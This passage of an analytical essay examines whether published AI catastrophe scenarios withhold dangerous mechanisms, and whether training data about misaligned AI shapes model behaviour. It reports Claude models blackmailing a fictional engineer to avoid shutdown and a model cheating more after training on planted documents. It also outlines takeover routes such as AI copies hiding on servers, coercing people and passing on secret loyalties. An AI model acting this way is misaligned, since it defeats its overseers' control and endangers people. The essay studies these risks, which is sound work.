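The good examples had a large effect, including on questions they did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Random choices would be misaligned 50 per cent of the time, so adding the bad examples moved the model from slightly below chance to slightly above it. They made no difference on the textbook questions.

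Removing discussion of AI had a bigger effect, but the filter flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, including ordinary talk about AI as well as material about evil robots. The 14-point improvement on the article questions could have come from removing catastrophe scenarios, film villains, complaints about chatbots or some combination.

All four versions then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful and harmless, the ordinary model still chose misaligned actions 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with good examples. But the model with extra bad examples was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. However, they found lasting harm in some versions where they added the bad examples late in pretraining.

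The researchers acknowledge that the study's models are much less capable than the leading ones, that they could not afford to repeat the training runs, and that picking one of two answers is very different from doing a real task.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim about its own models. In the company's tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this to a gap in post-training, which consisted mostly of chat and hardly covered situations where the model acts through software tools. They think the model fell back on ideas about AIs from pretraining, which it "most likely learned" from science fiction. The company was blunter on social media, where it said it believed the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted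 in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

Some evidence supports this. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the situation had a name other than Claude, as if it had dropped the character that post-training gave it. In one experiment, stories about AIs that behave well, combined with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories did not concern blackmail.

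But good stories can improve a model's conduct even if bad stories did not cause the problem. A direct test would be to remove the science fiction, pretrain again and check whether the blackmail stopped. Kutasov and colleagues also got excellent results from a small set of conversations in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas. If that is enough to fix the problem, the company has little reason to care whether science fiction caused it.

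The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has responded to the accusation that its story might make itself come true. Its post *Against misalignment as self-fulfilling* argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining, since the internet is full of stories about murderous robots, yet Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be. The post also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on fake documents that described it as habitually cheating at its tasks. Claude cheated more afterwards, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the tendency.

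The blackmail case is a problem for this argument because it suggests that post-training can miss things. A reader raised much the same objection under the post, saying that a model may go back to playing characters from pretraining when a situation is far enough from its post-training. AI Futures Project expects post-training to matter more as companies spend more on it. That would help only if the training covered the situations that matter, and a catastrophe scenario is about situations no one has trained for.

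### One scenario among trillions of words

A 30,000-word scenario is roughly 40,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about misaligned AI to the training data, as much text as 137,500 such scenarios. This raised misaligned choices by six percentage points on one set of questions and did not raise them on the other. If the effect were proportional to the amount of text, a single scenario would add about 0.00004 percentage points, and less in a larger training set.

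The AI Futures Project calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean". A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* also doubts that self-censorship would matter among trillions of other tokens.

The effect is probably not proportional to the amount of text, though. In the study, 500 million tokens of artificial documents near the end of pretraining changed the model's choices more than ten times as much text did when spread throughout. A well-known scenario also gets summaries, reviews and imitations, which add to its share of the data. AI Futures Project adds that if its story proved eerily accurate, an AI might identify with the AI in the story instead of with the Terminator, though the group doesn't expect the story to be that accurate. One expert it consulted was more concerned about research papers that describe misconduct by a named model, since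 a later model might think it is that model.

None of this suggests that one author's restraint matters much. Models might behave somewhat better if all such writing disappeared, but novelists and film-makers will keep producing it. Developers can do much more, since they can leave the texts out of training data or add better ones. AI Futures Project makes the same point and says that anyone who is worried should support research on cleaning the data.

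O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts, unlike general tendencies such as rudeness, from a small subset of their training documents. Even a short scenario would matter if it contained the only public description of a working method, but cutting a passage that repeated what was already in a hundred papers would achieve almost nothing.

The filtering experiments can't show how much a single original passage would matter. They test facts from a large scientific literature, and models that had learned little of the subject after 300 million tokens of that literature would hardly have learned it from a few paragraphs of fiction. People more often fear that a scenario will contain an idea hazard, a new combination of things the model has already learned. The experiments didn't test whether a model would learn such an idea from one text and use it, and a sufficiently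 capable model might come up with the idea without the text.

For an author who wants to leave out a real mechanism, a vague sentence is probably safer than a convincing false mechanism. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar to the false version by mixing incorrect biology into the training data. This did not reliably suppress the models' knowledge, and their test scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

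### Canary strings

An author could also publish everything and ask developers not to train on it, usually by including a canary string, a unique run of characters that developers can search for to exclude the page. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a forum post, traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large 2022 collection of tests for language models. A model that has trained on the answers to a test can score well from memory, so the creators of BIG-bench wanted developers to filter the tests out. Other test-makers adopted the idea, and some people put the string in blog posts about testing AI.

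Developers do not seem to consistently exclude pages containing canary strings from training data. A model that can recite the BIG-bench canary string has very likely trained on pages containing it. *Reasons to care about canary strings* lists five models that can: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 recites the string reliably and encourages readers to test this.

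Reciting the canary string doesn't prove that a model trained on the tests. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* notes that the string can also appear in posts that only discuss them. This makes little difference to someone who has put a canary string in a story, because either way the string failed to keep at least one page containing it out of the training data.

Google chose not to filter on canary strings. Instead, it searches its data for the contents of the tests, which can catch a copied question even if the copy omits the string. This is a sensible way to keep tests out of the data, but it would not catch a scenario, which contains no test questions. Anthropic's public statements often strongly imply that it does filter on the strings, but how the string got into Claude Opus 4.5 remains unexplained.

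Site owners can also try to block the programs that collect text for training. In another comment under Turner's post, the commenter says that people who discuss misaligned AI have a responsibility to do this, but admits that none of the methods is foolproof. Blocking these programs on one site also doesn't stop them from collecting copies and quotations on other sites.

Hardly any scenario authors have said how they deal with AI training data. AI Futures Project is the clearest example of a group that has discussed the question, and it decided to keep writing. No well-known scenario seems to include a statement that its author cut or marked text to keep it out of training data. Some authors may have done so quietly, but a sceptic has no reason to assume that a missing attack mechanism was left out for that purpose.

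Other people have started writing text meant to be used as training data. Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI in some of their experiments, and they thank a team called Hyperstition for them.

### What an author would have to cut

A story might feature a household robot whose owner has told it to stay indoors. The robot decides to leave, lies to its owner about its plans, and gets out by reaching past the wards of an old lock with a hooked tool.

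An author worried that the story would teach a model how to pick locks could cut the tool and the wards and have the robot simply open the lock. The story would lose very little. An author worried that a model would imitate the robot could keep the whole paragraph about the lock, because the concern would be the robot's disobedience and lying, and there is hardly a story without them. A locksmith's manual raises only the first worry, since it contains a usable method but no robot.

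Developers may be able to cut technical detail from training data themselves and keep the rest of each document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that filters individual tokens, and reports that it works even when the labels marking what to remove are imperfect. Such a filter could in principle remove mentions of the hooked tool and keep those of the robot, while human readers still got the full text.

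Preventing models from imitating the AI in a story might not require deleting the story. In the documents that worked so well for Tice and colleagues, the AI often considers the misaligned action and then rejects it. A story could therefore include an AI thinking about escaping, and even about how to do it, as long as it decides not to. But a catastrophe scenario is usually a warning about an AI that makes the wrong choice. Changing that choice would make it a different piece of writing, which might not persuade anyone to take precautions.

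The worry about imitation is therefore a poor explanation for most missing attack routes. An author who describes a scheming AI but leaves out how it made the pathogen has kept the part that might set a bad example. Only the worry about knowledge, or one of the reasons about human readers, supports leaving out the method.

An account of exactly how an AI deceived its developers raises both worries, because it gives a model a method as well as an example. Chen and colleagues suggest that companies might filter research papers on effective strategies for AI misbehaviour out of training data, since this could leave models both less able and less inclined to misbehave. The same argument would apply to the most detailed parts of an AI takeover scenario, which are also the parts a critic would most want to check.

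## What published AI catastrophe scenarios describe and what they leave out

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that he will not go into detail about how to make biological weapons, "for reasons that should be obvious". Authors are seldom this direct, and more often omit details without comment or give a reason other than the risk of helping attackers.

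If authors tend to leave out the attacks most likely to work, the published attacks will look less convincing than the full set would to anyone who judges the danger from the public record. It is hard to tell whether they do, but comparing a few well-known texts is a start.

### Six scenarios

The two endings of *AI 2027* describe different attacks. In the race ending, the AI wins people's trust through office politics and lobbying, directs the building of a robot economy, and only then releases its pathogens. Drones kill the few survivors. In the slowdown ending, people keep control of their AI. When they ask it for the most dangerous thing it could do, it offers plans for releasing "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. *AI 2027* includes no details of these plans.

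In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes that a company has trained an AI that can do anything a person can do from a computer, and that its copies cooperate to overthrow humanity. With the computing power it used for training, the company could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies would need somewhere to operate without anyone switching them off. They might recruit people through deception, threats or promises and have them rent servers, or stay on the company's own machines and pretend to do useful work. From there they could build or seize enough military equipment to win. Karnofsky mentions bioweapons only as an example in brackets.

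Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, usually illustrates the danger with nanotechnology, meaning machines on the scale of molecules. In *AGI Ruin*, he describes an AI that orders custom molecules over the internet and gets someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix them. The result is a microscopic factory that can build more advanced machines. He offers this as a lower bound on what a powerful enough AI could do.

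In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the attackers are people. A head of state could replace soldiers with robots that obey only him. The head of an AI company could order its AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty to the next until it reached military systems. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to design weapons, hack into military robots or plan a takeover.

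Amodei worries most about a terrorist or a disturbed loner with an AI adviser. He says the AI could guide someone of average ability through a process lasting weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer. He says the process includes specific steps that are not widely known, but he does not describe them.

| Text | Outlined step by step | Only named | Stated reason for leaving things out |
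|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Lobbying and office politics, the robot economy, the release of the pathogens | The pathogens' design and production, the drones | Simplicity and word count (given later, in a forum comment) |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | How company executives could give an AI secret loyalties | Mirror life | None given with the passage |
| Cold Takes | Recruiting and threatening people, hiding on company servers, setting up a protected base | Bioweapons, mass hacking | The routes are only examples, and the argument does not depend on any one of them |
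| *AGI Ruin* | From ordering molecules to building a microscopic factory | The design of the molecules and machines | The example is only a lower bound |
| Forethought | Loyal robot soldiers, secret loyalties passed between generations of AI | New weapons | None in the summary |
| Amodei | How an AI would coach an unskilled attacker, why mirror life could spread | Making an ordinary biological weapon | The reasons "should be obvious" |

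The level of detail varies even within a single text. *AI 2027* has a box of about 500 words on how fast a robot economy could grow, with comparisons to wartime factories, car plants and algae, but only about 25 words on the release of the pathogens that kill almost everyone. We would expect this difference if the writers avoided explaining dangerous things.

However, the story is just as brief about weapons that raise no such worry. A single sentence covers insect-sized drones that poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, and new missiles and interceptors. The AI also doesn't release the pathogens until 2030, though people lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027. By 2030 it could presumably have killed them in many other ways, so the authors had little reason to dwell on the one it used.

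The uneven detail in Amodei's essay is easier to connect to the information hazard norm. He spends a long paragraph explaining that mirror life might spread unchecked because existing enzymes could not break it down. Scientists had already warned about this publicly in 2024, and nobody can make such an organism yet. He says less about weapons that somebody might be able to build.

Forethought describes its mechanisms in more detail than the others do, and its recommendations depend on them. A reader who understands how one generation of AI could pass a hidden loyalty to the next can see why Forethought wants developers to audit their models, training data and code. Very few people could misuse the description, because only an AI company or a government could carry out the plan, but those few are quite likely to read it.

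### The selection argument

If authors know of many attack routes and are less likely to publish the ones that would work, readers see an unrepresentative sample. A critic who refutes every published route may then have refuted only the weak ones, and may underestimate the danger.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. An author knows ten routes. Five are hazardous to print. Each of these has a 4 per cent chance of succeeding, and the author prints it with a probability of 10 per cent. The other five are safe to print. Each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, and the author prints it with a probability of 90 per cent. On average, the author prints half a hazardous route and four and a half safe ones, or five in all. Their average chance of success is:

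(0.5 × 4% + 4.5 × 1%) ÷ 5 = 1.3%

The average chance of success for all ten routes is 2.5 per cent, almost twice the average for the published ones. The totals differ even more, with the ten chances adding up to 25 percentage points and those of the published routes to 6.5. A reader who assumed that the author had published every route would see only about a quarter of the danger.

Now suppose that hazard has nothing to do with plausibility, so that the hazardous routes and the safe ones both average 2.5 per cent. The author still prints the hazardous ones far less often, but the printed routes now average:

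(0.5 × 2.5% + 4.5 × 2.5%) ÷ 5 = 2.5%

The published routes are now a fair sample, so their average is no longer biased, although the reader still sees only half of all routes. If the original 4 and 1 per cent were swapped, so that the routes safe to publish were the more plausible ones, the published average would be 3.7 per cent, making the typical route look more dangerous than it is.

The general rule is:

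printed average − true average = covariance of (chance of printing, chance of success) ÷ average chance of printing

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the first example, the covariance is −0.6 percentage points, and dividing it by the average chance of printing, 0.5, gives the gap of −1.2 points. When the two quantities are unrelated, the covariance is zero and so is the gap. The argument therefore depends on showing both that authors withhold things and that what they withhold is more likely to work than what they print.

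There is some reason to expect the attack mechanisms in published scenarios to be less plausible than those left out. Bostrom defines information hazards as risks from spreading true information, and there is little reason to withhold a plan that could not work. But the hazard depends on what human readers could do, while the plausibility of a takeover scenario depends on what a far more capable AI could do. For example, nanotechnology that no laboratory can build is safe to describe in print, but that is not evidence about whether a superintelligence could build it. Hazard and plausibility should be more closely linked in scenarios like Amodei's, where the attacker is a person using an AI system.

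Authors also leave out routes that readers would find ridiculous. *AI 2027*, for example, omits an AI that can talk anyone into anything for this reason. If ridiculous-sounding routes are usually less likely to work, omitting them makes the published routes more likely to work on average, which partly offsets the effect of the information hazard norm. But a superintelligence might find that some of them work very well, and omitting those would add to the norm's effect.

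The example also assumes that an author either prints a route or hides it completely. The six texts tend to name the hazardous route but leave out how it works. Suppose the author in the example names all ten routes but outlines only the five safe ones. A critic who examines those five will find routes with a 1 per cent chance of success. The critic will be badly wrong to assume that the other five are similar, but will at least know that they exist.

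### Other explanations for the gaps

Readers have urged Yudkowsky to talk about pandemics instead of nanotechnology, which many people find far-fetched. In an online discussion, he gave two reasons for not doing so. First, an AI that killed everyone with a virus would lose the people who keep its computers running, so before attacking it would need its own means of manufacturing, which nanotechnology would provide. Second, he fears that people would start thinking of film plots in which the heroes defeat the pandemic and hunt down the AI, when his point is that in reality everyone would just fall over dead.

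Neither reason involves information hazards. Someone counting missing routes might well record Yudkowsky's pandemic as a dangerous idea he withheld, but he says he left it out because it did not serve his purpose.

Other people in the discussion were not convinced. One suggested that an AI could wait for people to build capable robots and self-sustaining data centres, then attack. *AI 2027*'s race ending is similar, which suggests that a pathogen can fit into a takeover story if the robots and data centres come first. Another participant had tried telling a pandemic story to fewer than ten people, and thought they found it more convincing and less like science fiction. That is very little evidence, but Yudkowsky offered none for his own guess about how readers would react.

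He has also said that he uses nanotechnology because others had already analysed in some detail what it could physically achieve, which let him claim a lower bound. This is also a selection effect, but it favours routes that have already been written about publicly. An early version of the example is more than ten years old, so he can hardly have chosen it with today's language models and their training data in mind.

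*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has given a more ordinary reason for the scenario's simple account of the attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had objected that a biological attack was unlikely to wipe out humanity as cleanly as it does in the story. Kokotajlo (2025) replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that real events would probably be messier, perhaps more like a chaotic war, but that the team was "under pressure to keep things simple and wordcount low". He still expected humanity to lose, because by then the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position.

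The quick, clean attack was partly a storytelling decision, so showing that it is too clean does little to weaken the forecast. Word count explains why the team had to cut something, but not why they gave 500 words to robots and 25 to pathogens.

Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells a single story of human extinction. In *One Extinction Scenario*, a page that accompanies the book, they say that the story is not a prediction and that they would have explored several in a longer book. They argue that the outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the path, because many paths end just as badly. Where they could, they gave the AI more than one option at a given point in the plot.

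Some people go further and say there is no point in guessing. Under Kokotajlo's post, the commenter abramdemski wrote that if a misaligned superintelligence arises, its way of killing humans will probably be better than any specific plan people can come up with. If that is right, every published scenario understates the danger, even those written without withholding anything, because no one has thought of the missing methods. Publishing everything anyone knows would then not help.

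Refuting published mechanisms does not count against this view, just as it does not count against *AI 2027*'s comparison to chess. Another commenter observed that arguments about mechanisms often seem to be a proxy for the real disagreement over how much smarter than humans the AI will be.

Amodei writes that the risk of AIs acting against people on their own initiative is worth taking seriously even without a specific, narrow story of how it would happen. But he also accuses the more extreme pessimists of mistaking a vague argument about incentives for definitive proof that a disaster will happen.

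An author may have several reasons for leaving something out and state only the most convenient one. Someone who worries about information hazards might also avoid saying so, because announcing a secret can draw attention to it. Silence about hazards is therefore only weak evidence that an author was not thinking about them. But a critic cannot treat both silence and open refusal as signs of the norm, because then no evidence could count against the claim that the norm explains the omission.

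### The AI-box transcripts

The best-known withheld mechanism in this literature is a method of persuasion. In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, one person plays an AI confined to a computer, and another plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. They talk by text for two hours, and the gatekeeper can keep refusing. Yudkowsky reported that he had persuaded gatekeepers to release him, and two of them confirmed it. No outsider knows what he said, because his rules forbid both players from revealing anything but the outcome without consent.

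Many people found the result baffling. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible*, Yudkowsky quotes one reader who could not see why anyone would take the AI player seriously with $10 at stake and suspected fakery or "creepy mind-control powers".

When readers discussed why he kept the method private, the reason that came up was hindsight bias, the tendency to find something obvious once one knows how it turned out. Someone reading the winning argument in comfort would probably decide that it would never have worked on them. The concern was that readers would underrate the argument, not that they would use it on somebody. A commenter on the forum LessWrong with the username a lutes wanted the human "weakness" made public despite this effect.

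If so, this is a selection effect that the ten-route example does not include. The author withholds a mechanism because it worked on someone but would look weak in print.

Whether the secrecy matters depends on what the experiment is supposed to show. Its defenders say it is meant to refute the claim that no AI, however skilled, could talk its way out. One success is enough to do that, even if the details stay secret, provided the players are honest. Defenders add that the gatekeeper's task was fairly easy, because a real gatekeeper would have to hold out for much longer than two hours, and against something cleverer than Yudkowsky.

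The outcome does not show how often the method would work or on whom. One sceptic compared it to a conjuring trick, which might seem much less impressive to someone who knew how it was done. He pointed out that a scientist with a reliable method would publish it and repeat the demonstration.

Other people have since played the game, and some have released full transcripts. One commenter noticed that the games with transcripts get the most discussion because outsiders can examine them in detail. The games that shape people's opinion of the experiment are therefore the ones whose players agreed to publish, and there is no reason to think they are typical. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is now a much better source for a critic who wants to know how persuasive AI is.

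### Biological attack is a common topic

If the norm kept whole topics out of print, biological attack ought to be hard to find, but it comes up constantly. It is in both endings of *AI 2027*. Karnofsky mentions it, and Amodei calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about". The press discusses it under headlines such as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

Private conversations provide the best evidence against the idea that authors publish harmless topics and keep the frightening ones to themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that its journalists ask almost every AI leader and developer they meet which AI risk worries them most, and almost all name a killer pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. This is a rare chance to compare private answers with public ones, and people in the industry and others name the same danger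 in public.

The comparison has limits. As Axios explains it, the leaders fear that AI could help a bad actor create a pathogen, which is a different danger from an AI that attacks by itself. People may also tell a journalist less than they tell a colleague. And the word "pathogen" is so broad that an executive might have in mind a specific method unlike anything in print.

The evidence adds no detail about the design and production of a pathogen, and the published texts only name these steps, which is the first level of the scale. Amodei comes closest to giving evidence, saying that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He does not give the starting likelihood, which a reader would need to judge the uplift.

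He also mentions an MIT study in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He does not name the companies, and Bakerlee and Alexanian set the same limit in their guidance.

Outsiders can still argue with much of Amodei's case, including his reply to the objection he considers strongest, without knowing any laboratory steps. That objection resembles the doubt in the 80,000 Hours interviews about how hard attackers would try. It is that people who want to kill at random might infect themselves and could not choose their victims, and that few disturbed people have the patience for months of careful work. Amodei replies that some terrorists are very patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were, and that one attack would be enough.

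Critics seem to focus on the parts of a scenario that are described in detail. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* covers the killing of humanity in one sentence and is mostly about computing power, the speed of AI research and company revenues. The reviewer calculates that the company in the story would have only about 25 top-end chips for each of its 200,000 automated programmers, and argues that a shortage of chips for experiments would slow its research. He could do this because the *AI 2027* team had published its numbers. He may also have thought the pathogens were beside the point, since they matter only if a superintelligence arrives first.

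Readers can also see when a scenario's account of the AI industry goes out of date. By the start of 2026, several companies were competing for the lead, and the single dominant company in *AI 2027* looked less realistic. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives the leading company two rivals that are only a month behind. An ordinary reader could not notice a similar problem with the pathogens in a scenario.

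Yudkowsky outlined his nanotechnology scenario step by step, which gave the blogger titotal enough detail to investigate it in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. A physicist answered titotal's questions about the experimental side.

### Computer attacks

Amodei gives cyberattacks a single paragraph because he thinks they are much less likely to kill people and there is at least some hope that defenders can keep up. Neither reason concerns what is safe to publish. He gives the most space to the subject whose details are the most dangerous, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a simple version of the selection argument.

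He also points out that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, some of them on a large scale and for state espionage. More followed in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to contain them. AI companies and independent investigators published accounts of these break-ins, so public knowledge of this route no longer depends on what scenario writers choose to include. A critic who doubts a fictional break-in can compare it with how the agents in real ones got in, whether they worked together and how long it took anyone to notice.

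Incident reports are also selective. Companies may leave out technical details to protect their systems or reputations, and undetected intrusions go unreported. A break-in is also only one early step in most takeover stories. But outsiders can at least compare fictional break-ins with real ones, which they can't do for AI-made pandemics because none has occurred.

### Measuring the tilt

Six famous texts cannot show whether scenarios in general lean towards what is safe to print. A content analysis could give a better answer. In this kind of study, several people classify a large body of writing according to fixed rules. One way to do it would be as follows:

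1. Collect every scenario that meets written criteria over a certain period. Include thrillers and government exercises by people who have probably never heard of the norm.
2. Divide each attack into steps. Two coders who do not know the purpose of the study independently record whether the text names each step, outlines it or gives usable instructions, and how many words it spends on it.
3. Ask a separate panel of specialists, who have not seen the texts, to rate each step on two questions. How much would a full description help a human attacker today? How likely is a very capable AI to manage the step?
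4. Have the coders rate how much the plot depends on each step, so that nobody mistakes a minor scene for a guarded secret.
5. Compare steps that are about equally plausible and equally important to the plot, and see whether the detail drops as the hazard rises.

The thrillers are a useful comparison because any writer might skip the laboratory work for ordinary reasons unrelated to the norm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thriller writers average 100 words on a safe step and 60 on a hazardous one, while authors who know about the norm average 100 and 20. Both groups write less about hazardous steps, but only the extra drop from 60 to 20 could be an effect of the norm. Some of that drop might have other causes, such as novelists being more willing to make up the biology.

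The competing explanations also predict gaps in different places:

| Explanation | Where the detail should be thinnest |
|---|---|
| The description could help a human attacker | Steps that a skilled person could carry out now or fairly soon |
| The author was short of space | Most steps, with the gaps shrinking in longer texts |
| Nobody can foresee a superior mind's plan | Steps that need more than human ability |
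| The author wants readers to believe the story | Steps that sound like science fiction |

Amodei's essay fits the first row. Yudkowsky's example fits neither of the last two rows, because he outlines a route that would need superhuman ability and that many readers find far-fetched. A large sample would show which pattern is more common.

Content analysis can measure only what is in the texts. It would show that an author named a pathogen and gave no further detail, but it would miss an attack route that the author left out entirely. Researchers could learn more with little effort by asking authors what they cut and why, and authors could answer in general terms without describing the omitted material. Some would refuse, and others might remember their motives as better than they were.

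To fill in the numbers in the ten-route example, researchers would have to ask specialists in confidence to list the routes they know, rate how likely each is to work, and say whether they have seen it in print. The answers would show whether specialists think the unpublished routes are more likely to work. They would also form a ranked list of the most promising ways to cause a catastrophe, which would be a severe attention hazard. The researchers could publish the correlation between hazard and plausibility but not the list, so outsiders would have to take the ratings on trust.

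## What happened when critics tested published mechanisms

Critics can test published mechanisms without seeing anyone's private list, and two have done so in detail. A physicist who writes as titotal investigated the nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's example, and Vitalik Buterin examined the attack that ends *AI 2027*. Both found serious problems. Defenders mostly replied that these problems made little difference to the danger.

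### Diamondoid bacteria

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes a microscopic factory that builds "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone. Titotal, whose research involves simulating matter at this scale, published *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* in September 2023.

He found no scientific literature on diamondoid bacteria, and the phrase seems to come from a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. But there was a real research programme on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which means building diamond-like structures by using mechanical force to position atoms or molecules precisely. In the early 2000s, a group led by two theorists, Freitas and Merkle, set out to use this method to build a "nanofactory" that could make almost anything, including a copy of itself. They hoped to finish the first three of four stages by 2023 and have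 commercial nanofactories by 2030.

As far as titotal could tell, everything the group published was theory or simulation. He went through one representative paper, about a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At that scale, a tool has to form a chemical bond with its cargo and then break that bond at the right moment, rather than simply gripping the cargo and letting go. Titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the foundation and then ripping your hand away.

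In the simulations, the tool was stable on its own, but two tools would fuse if their tips met, which is awkward for a factory that needs huge numbers of them working side by side. The carbon atoms also tended to come away with the tool when it pulled back, because that took less energy than staying on the surface. The better of two designs failed in four out of five simulated attempts, and the other failed every time. A later paper reported that the better design worked every time in a more advanced simulation. Titotal found this surprising but said he didn't know enough to judge, and commenters suggested physical reasons why the later result might be right.

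The experimental evidence was worse for the idea. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, ran the only experimental team in the collaboration. He had joined despite having written a detailed critique of the whole approach in 2004. He told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poorly resolved images from an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip over it.

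The tip caused much of the trouble. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so they had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. Apparently only one group had ever managed to image the atoms of a diamond surface with this kind of microscope. Without an image, nobody could tell whether the carbon atoms had landed. Moriarty's team moved to silicon, where they got a tiny mechanical switch to work.

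Titotal found almost no mention of the diamond research after 2013, though a commenter knew of two or three companies still pursuing it. Titotal guessed that nanofactories would take at least 60 years at the current rate, if they ever came, and that they would not use diamondoid. Moriarty pointed out that researchers had spelled out the IBM logo in individual xenon atoms 33 years earlier, but that nobody had since used such tools to build even a simple three-dimensional structure.

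Most of this evidence is about human researchers. Titotal's discussion of AI, which has become outdated faster than his discussion of chemistry, covered roughly the next decade and explicitly assumed that there would be no intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. He expected machine learning to speed up calculations and some laboratory work, but thought people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why experiments failed.

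### How defenders of the nanotechnology example replied

One commenter argued that titotal had answered the wrong question. The commenter agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce nanofactories in our lifetimes, but argued that a million superintelligences might manage it in a few years. The commenter "wildly" guessed a 50 per cent chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only a 5 per cent chance that it would use diamondoid.

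Titotal put the chance of success with diamondoid at between 0 and 10 per cent, even with a million cooperating superintelligences. The two therefore more or less agreed about the mechanism in Yudkowsky's example, but disagreed about the other machines a superintelligence might build instead and about whether a million superintelligences would soon exist.

They also disagreed about how much experiments would slow an AI down. Titotal argued that an AI using human laboratories would have to work at human speed, while an automated laboratory would take more than a few years to build. The commenter thought it might take less than a year if the AI had an obedient nation of people to help. Titotal asked whether someone in that nation would tip others off.

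Yudkowsky defended the example by changing its wording. He wrote that he had mostly switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry about the lack of any known way to build with diamond. Titotal replied that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, so the new phrase made the claim almost impossible to look up.

Another commenter said that highly engineered bacteria would work, but that explaining which kind would be a serious information hazard. Someone replied that there was no need to worry because they knew how to stop any engineered bacteria, but wouldn't explain how for the same reason. An outsider has no more reason to believe one claim than the other.

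One commenter offered a more substantial defence, pointing out that Eric Drexler, whose ideas inspired the research, chose diamond as a deliberately hard test case and never said that nanofactories had to begin with it. The failure to build with diamond is therefore weaker evidence against nanotechnology in general than it seems. But the commenter also thought the failure showed how optimistic Drexler had been about practical obstacles, which would affect other materials too.

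By 2025 Yudkowsky was telling the story in a different order. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and summarises its story about an AI called Sable. Sable steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It invents microscopic self-replicating factories only after it has become a true superintelligence. Yudkowsky had previously resisted using a pandemic as his example, though the change may have had nothing to do with titotal.

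The order matters to anyone planning a defence. If an AI can build self-replicating machines in a closet, people may get no warning. If it needs mines, factories and ships, it has to persuade people to let it build them, and those people have years to notice something wrong. One forum commenter thought a slightly superhuman AI with nothing better than robot factories might give people two or three chances to get its goals right. Ruling out the nanotechnology route could therefore change what people should do, even if it barely changed the estimated chance of extinction.

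### Buterin's case for defence

Buterin accepted most of *AI 2027* for the sake of argument, including the superhuman AI with bad goals, but criticised the final steps. He mainly objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. Kokotajlo reposted the critique in July 2025 and added comments as he read.

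His biological argument starts from a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if defences keep the number below one. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate testing and quarantine threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system by half as much again:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

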